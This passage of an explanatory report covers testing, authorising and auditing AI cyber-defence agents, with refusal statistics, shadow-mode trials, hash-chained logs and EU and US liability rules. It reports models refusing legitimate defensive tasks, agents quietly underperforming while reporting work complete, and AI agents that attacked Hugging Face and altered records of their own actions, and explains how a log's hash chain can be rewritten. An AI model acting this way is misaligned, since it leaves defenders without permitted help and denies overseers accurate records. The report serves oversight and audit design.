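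*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes stricter scoring, which deducts 20 points for wrong or missing containment and another 20 for choosing the wrong machines. In *StateFence* (2026), a single unsafe action fails the whole case, even if the model also proposed a correct one. That seems the right rule for an agent that can act on live systems, since isolating an intruder's laptop doesn't make up for wrongly isolating a hospital's booking system.

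Patching is easier to score. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and earned points for speed and accuracy, DARPA reports. A system had to prove each flaw by supplying an input that crashed the program, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Testers can rerun that input after the repair. The systems patched about two-thirds of the flaws they found, and the finalists then released their software as open source. The contest didn't settle whether systems should install such patches without human supervision. Fully autonomous fixing was still an aim when Britain announced its Cyber Shield 11 months after the final.

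### Failures that look like success

If an agent isolates the wrong server, a user will complain, but if it refuses to do part of its job or quietly does it badly, the only evidence may be a report that looks fine.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The paper suggests that models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers often make them too.

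The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The three models date from 2024. Vague or generic help counted as refusal, and software identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a check of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals and human reviewers counted 35%, so the published rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues also treat every request as legitimate defence because it came from the competition, but one refused request was for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network. Only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorisation, and students may have mentioned it mainly when they expected a refusal.

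Models still refuse some defensive work. In July 2026, the commercial models that Hugging Face first tried blocked its analysis of a real attack. In *SecRespond*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, which involved a worm, and the paper averaged its results over the other nine. Counting the refused case as zero would have lowered its score for finding problems to 71.1% and moved it from first place to eighth. A defender still has to deal with attacks that its model refuses to analyse, so a test should count a refusal as a failure and check whether the agent reports it.

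Silent underperformance is harder to catch. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent whose model refuses one step may leave a system exposed while reporting the job as complete. An agent could also do the step badly and report the same thing. Their study suggests testing an agent by giving it the same task under two descriptions and comparing the results. When they reworded requests for the same tasks to leave out the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Tasks with known answers also make better tests than tasks for which the agent's own report is the only evidence.

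Many defence systems divide triage, investigation and containment among several agents. Even if each agent passes its own test, the team could isolate a laptop that none of them has checked, because each acts as though another had. Testers therefore have to examine the whole team in the arrangement that will go live.

### Shadow mode, limited authority and drills

In shadow mode, the agent monitors the organisation's real users instead of invented ones, and records what it would do without acting. Suppose it records at 2:05 a.m. that it would isolate the payroll clerk's laptop, and an analyst later closes the alert as a harmless script. The organisation learns about the mistake without delaying anyone's pay. Here too, analysts should reach their own verdicts before they see the agent's. The trial also needs to last long enough to include a payday, a large software update and a holiday, when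 ordinary work looks most unusual.

A clean record in shadow mode is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that is wrong in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of making 300 correct proposals in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a record of that length is only just enough to make an error rate above 1% unlikely. Even that holds only if the cases are independent and typical of later ones. An agent that may isolate servers might propose doing so three times a year, and at that rate 300 proposals would take 100 years. Testers can add staged attacks and recordings of old incidents, but the result then depends partly on how realistic those are.

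Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. The laptop stays connected, so everything the agent sees after 2:05 comes from a network where it never acted. An intruder who would have fled to another machine has no reason to, and nobody finds out whether the isolation command would have worked.

Giving the agent limited authority on live systems fills some of these gaps. An organisation might let it isolate 50 laptops whose users have agreed to it, during office hours, with someone ready to reconnect them. The organisation would learn whether the command works, what else stops working and how long the repair takes. Because of the limits that make this stage safe, success with the laptops is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a database server at night.

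Drills continue after the system goes live. The FBI's test with a practice account is a small example. A fuller drill might include an unannounced attack at night, an order to a busy agent, a rollback, and the sudden loss of the language model the agent depends on. Some drills should contain no attack. For example, a staged but approved file migration checks whether the system leaves legitimate work alone. The CAGE challenge includes an attacker that does nothing, which provides a similar check.

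### Granting and withdrawing authority

An organisation can grant authority for one action on one class of machine at a time, so that good results with laptops don't automatically open the way to servers. The evidence supports four conditions for each grant:

- On an emulated network with active users, the system does less harm than having no automated defender, counting the harm from its own actions.
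- In shadow mode, its error rate for this action stays below the limit set by the service owner, over enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation.
- Staff have overridden and reversed the action in rehearsals, including at night.
- Testers who didn't build the system have looked for refusals and skipped checks as well as wrong actions.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For the production line in the earlier example, where the software needed to be 90% sure of an attack, about 30 correct proposals in a row would be reasonable evidence that it is right that often on average. For a 99% standard, it would take about 300. Even after such a run, the evidence in the next case may be weaker.

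Withdrawing an agent's authority to act should require less evidence than granting it, because returning the agent to an advisory role slows the response somewhat, while a faulty agent can keep disconnecting machines. SecODD already removes authority after a failed rollback rehearsal. A second wrong isolation of the same kind, a missed staged attack or an unreported refusal would also be good grounds for withdrawal. The organisation can withdraw authority for only the affected action, so that a fault in isolating servers doesn't stop the agent from blocking a malicious address.

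A passed test also stops being valid when the system changes, even if the change is meant to improve it. In *SecRespond*, the newer Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% for planning repairs, compared with 50.7% for its predecessor, K2.5. Retraining can have a similar effect. When Rice and colleagues trained a defender three times with a repaired version of KEEP's method, changing only the random starting point, its average scores ranged from about −317 to −190. An organisation that rents its model from a provider should therefore stay on one version where it can, and repeat the tests before accepting a new one.

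The same applies to changes in the network, since renumbering the machines was enough to ruin the performance of one of King and colleagues' agents. A company knows when it has replaced its model or moved its payroll server, but it may not know when attackers change their methods. Contest scores may not reveal the risk either, as they didn't for the defender that failed against slower opponents. Permission to act on the live network therefore needs an expiry date, even when nothing inside the organisation has changed, and renewal should require testing the system against attacks it hasn't met before.

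## Auditing what the system did and who answers for it

Suppose an agent passes its tests, goes live and still isolates the payroll clerk's laptop the night before payday, so the company's salaries go out a day late. The fault could lie with the company as operator, the vendor that wrote the software, the managed security provider that runs it overnight, or the cloud provider that hosts the management server. Each would rather blame one of the others, so an auditor needs records that none of them could have rewritten.

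### Reconstructing one action

| Record | For the clerk's laptop | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert and log entries, exactly as the agent received them | Whether there was good reason for suspicion |
| Versions | The model, prompt, detection rules and policy in use at 02:05 | Which software decided, and whether someone had just changed it |
| Permission | The standing authority the agent relied on, and who issued it | Whether the agent had authority over this laptop on this night |
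| Command | The order, its target, time and signature | What the agent asked for |
| Result | The management server's reply, and a separate check that the laptop was offline | What actually happened |
| Override | Who released the laptop, and when | Whether people could step in, and how quickly |

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), which the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada published in July, calls for similar records. They include a trail from event to input, assessment and action, along with model and policy versions and cryptographically protected logs. The trail stops at the action, so an auditor who followed only that could miss that the command failed or that a person reversed it.

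Software versions are probably the easiest record to lose. A provider may replace a hosted model and withdraw the old one, so nobody can rerun the decision. Even with the right version, one rerun proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the saved version isolates the laptop in 90 of 100 reruns, the mistake is typical of that software. If it does so in two, the mistake was unusual, though a 2% error rate may still be too high for finance laptops.

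### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

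h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash of entry n. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, whereas SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:05:10, alert on finance-laptop-07 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 02:05:12, agent orders isolation | 3fa1 | b82c |
| 3 | 02:20:00, responder orders release | b82c | 59e7 |

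If someone changes entry 2 to read "responder orders isolation", its hash will no longer match the b82c stored in entry 3, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. Deleting entry 2 leaves a similar mismatch.

A forger who controls the whole store can get round this by also recalculating entry 3, which produces a consistent chain with a different final hash. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. The auditor can detect either change only if someone outside the forger's control holds a copy of the original final hash, 59e7, so the store needs to send its latest hash to such a party regularly. If it does so every ten minutes, a forger can still rewrite anything recorded since the last copy, which may cover enough time for an agent to isolate many laptops.

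An agent with write access to the store could be that forger, as could an intruder who had taken over the agent. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions. Allowing the agent only to add entries would be safer but not enough, because a chain preserves false entries too. Other components should therefore make the important records. The telemetry collector can record the input, the policy enforcement point can record the permission check, and the management server can record the command and its result. The agent can send its own explanation to the collector, which labels it as the agent's account.

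### What a complete log can't prove

A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain falsehoods. If an intruder planted a misleading error message, the log will include it. The agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision, and a recorded approval doesn't show that the approver read the request.

A log also can't show what would have happened if the agent had not acted. If the agent isolates a laptop that an intruder controls, the attack ends there, and nobody learns whether it would have reached the payroll system. This matters in disputes about compensation, because the harm from a wrong action is usually visible in the records, while the benefit of a right one has to be estimated. An audit based only on recorded harm will therefore tend to make automatic action look worse than it is.

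### One disputed isolation

In the case of the late salaries, the company's policy barred software from isolating finance laptops in the two days before payday. The agent isolated the laptop at 02:05, and the managed security provider's responder ordered its release at 02:20. The laptop came back online at 05:40, after the bank's 05:00 deadline.

The auditor starts with the permission, because it determines which other records matter.

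| What the records show | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The company never requested the payday rule, or entered the wrong payday | The company |
| The company requested the rule on Monday, but the managed provider had not installed it by Thursday night | The managed security provider |
| The rule was in force and the date was right, but the software allowed the isolation | The software vendor |
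| The cloud service accepted the release order at 02:20 but left it in a queue until 05:40 | The cloud provider, for the delay |

Suppose the second and fourth rows are both true. If the managed provider had installed the rule, the laptop would have stayed online. If the cloud service had delivered the release order, the laptop would have been back online with more than two and a half hours to spare. Either firm could have prevented the late salaries by doing its job, and nobody can work out from a log how to divide the blame between them. The company also bears some responsibility, because it accepted a design in which a release depended on a single cloud service.

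Who pays depends largely on the contracts. Cloud providers commonly limit compensation for an outage to a credit against the next bill, so the company could prove its case and still bear most of the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so a business couldn't use it to recover the cost of a late payroll.

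The company may also struggle to get the evidence, because the managed provider owns the record of when the rule went live and the cloud provider owns the record of the queue. Before a dispute arises, a company should therefore secure a contractual right to these records and have each firm send its latest hashes to the others.

### Incident reporting

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under NIS2, an event that compromises the availability of data or services is an incident even if no attacker is involved. A defence agent that wrongly takes a hospital's booking system offline may therefore cause a reportable incident. Managers must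 approve and oversee security measures, and NIS2 allows them to be held liable if the organisation breaches its duties.

Vendors also have reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or of a severe incident affecting its security. A vendor clearly has to report an intruder exploiting a flaw in its defence agent, but a model that isolates too many healthy laptops is much harder to fit into either category.

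In the United States, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a major incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These deadlines apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The law excludes events that someone causes in good faith at the system owner's specific request, so a contractor's mistaken isolation of a system might not have to be reported.

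In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that ask operators of highly capable agents to retain evidence, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force, because an outside organisation harmed by an agent can see only its own logs, and voluntary practices give it no right to the agent's.

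### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs throughout their life and to be designed so that people can override or stop them. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months could be too short for an intrusion discovered after a year, and the article on logging doesn't require tamper-evident records.

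None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed those for critical infrastructure and several other uses to 2 December 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management.

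Even then, these duties will probably not apply to most defence tools. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a "safety component", meaning it directly protects people or the physical infrastructure. The EU AI Act's *Recital 55* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders. It classes the tool as not high-risk, but the tool only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid.

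None of the examples covers a tool that itself cuts off a substation's controller. On one reading, such a tool is still used solely for cybersecurity, however drastic its actions. But McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists limiting possible harm and supervising another safety system among the functions of a safety component. A tool that disconnects an infected controller to stop a turbine from overspeeding performs a very similar function. The Commission's page also excludes a patrol robot at a heating plant partly because it can only detect problems, not intervene, which suggests that the ability to intervene matters.

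Whether the exclusion applies may depend largely on the word "solely" and on how the vendor describes its product, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its instructions and sales material. A vendor that advertises protection for turbines as well as networks would have a weaker claim to the exclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) can't settle this question, since they aren't binding and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

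The recital doesn't close a second route into the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment, or if it is such a product itself. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission considers AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices high-risk on this basis. A defence agent built into a router could therefore face stricter rules than one that protects a whole power company.

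### NIST's unfinished overlays

An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In October 2026, both agent overlays were still only proposed, and the project had published an outline only for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts.

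That outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), assumes that the organisation already has the controls in NIST's "moderate" baseline. This would be a poor starting point for a defence agent's logs, because only the "high" baseline requires storing logs on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically. If the agent overlays also start from the moderate baseline, they will need to add these two controls. An organisation can already adopt both from NIST's catalogue without waiting for the overlays.

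### Is governance too slow for machine-speed defence?

Yazdinejad and colleagues think existing rules have a more fundamental problem than missing details. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than people can judge, authorise or account for it. In their example, a power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, but approval procedures take minutes or longer.

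They argue that current governance rests on four assumptions that such a system breaks:

- An identifiable person makes each important decision.
- People notify others before they escalate.
- Observers can understand a decision while someone is making it.
- Responsibility stays within one territory.

They examine the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD's AI recommendation and the UN's cyber norms, and find that all three state values clearly but give little practical guidance for defences that act in milliseconds. Their remedy is to make the important decisions when people design the system. The operator defines an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, protected equipment, time limits and safe fallback states. Within it, the system must call in a person and restrict itself if

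t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t appears to be how long the automatic action has lasted, externality is the effect on other organisations, and T and the τ values are limits set in advance. Breaching any one limit is enough to require a call for help. Auditors would then check how often the system called for help unnecessarily and how often it failed to call when needed.

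The paper is right that nobody can approve an action at the moment it happens if it takes milliseconds, but it overstates how new this problem is. For decades, protective relays have cut off faulty power lines in a fraction of a second without anyone approving each cut, and utilities still answer for the settings. Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude fixed rules and playbooks from what they call agentic defence, so they could reply that relays are different because they follow a fixed rule. But that would make the problem one of discretion more than speed, because it would be just as hard to hold anyone responsible for a slow agent that chose among ten responses overnight. They also accept that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual or at an early stage.

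Their formula also brings back some of the delay. If isolating the substation exceeds the risk limit, the system has to ask for permission or fall back to a mode with less authority, and both take time. The operator can avoid this delay only by deciding beforehand that the substation is worth isolating without asking, and an auditor can find out which person made that decision.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but two essays from military and intelligence circles bear on it. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, published one of them, an argument that nobody has really authorised an action if the machine completes it too quickly for anyone to stop it. On this view, the commander has to answer for the result without having made the decision. The argument seems too strong for a narrow permission. If the head of payroll has allowed the system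 to isolate one class of laptop for one hour, she has made a real decision, even if she is asleep when it happens. The objection is much stronger against a permission such as "contain threats as necessary", because whoever wrote it can't have considered most of what it allows.

The same essay warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. An audit that checks one action at a time would miss this, so the auditor also needs to read the whole night's actions in order.

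The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that human review can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage, but asks whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything. The override and approval records partly show whether they are. If an analyst approved 200 isolations at an average of two seconds each, calling that human oversight would be misleading, regardless of the policy.

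### Should due care protect the operator?

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces an organisation's liability if it can show it took specified precautions. Ohio's 2018 safe harbour lets a business that follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, use this as a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. Connecticut's narrower 2021 law only rules out punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct. Neither law was written for a defence agent that wrongly shuts something down. The "safe harbor" in SecODD only organises evidence of due care.

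The best argument for extending the idea to autonomous defence is that it would encourage companies to keep good records. Anyone who sues a company can use a detailed log as evidence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a less detailed one. If protection depended on having an intact log, the same lawyer would insist on keeping it. A small water utility would also know in advance what it had to do, which is hard to work out from a general duty to be reasonable.

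But protection also changes how readily a company lets its software act. In the earlier example, waiting during a real attack cost £90,000 and wrongly isolating an ordinary laptop cost £10,000, so the software should act once the chance of an attack passed 10%. Suppose a wrong isolation also costs other people £80,000. The full cost of a mistake is then £90,000, and the right threshold is 50%. A safe harbour that let the company ignore other people's losses would bring its threshold back down to 10%. Without protection, the company may instead let its software act too rarely, because it pays for its mistakes but gets no credit when containing an intruder protects customers and neighbours.

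The worry about paperwork is that organisations can produce policies and certificates more easily than they can become competent. In the disputed isolation, the managed provider could have had an excellent written procedure for installing customers' rules and still left this one uninstalled since Monday. Unlike a bank, the water utility also can't afford a department to write such documents.

A narrow safe harbour based on performance would avoid much of this. To qualify, the operator would have to produce intact records of the disputed action and dated results from drills showing how often staff released a machine in time, including at night. It would lose the protection if it had ignored an earlier mistake of the same kind. Even then, it seems better to follow Connecticut and bar only punitive damages, so that people who lose money because of someone else's defence agent can still recover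 it.
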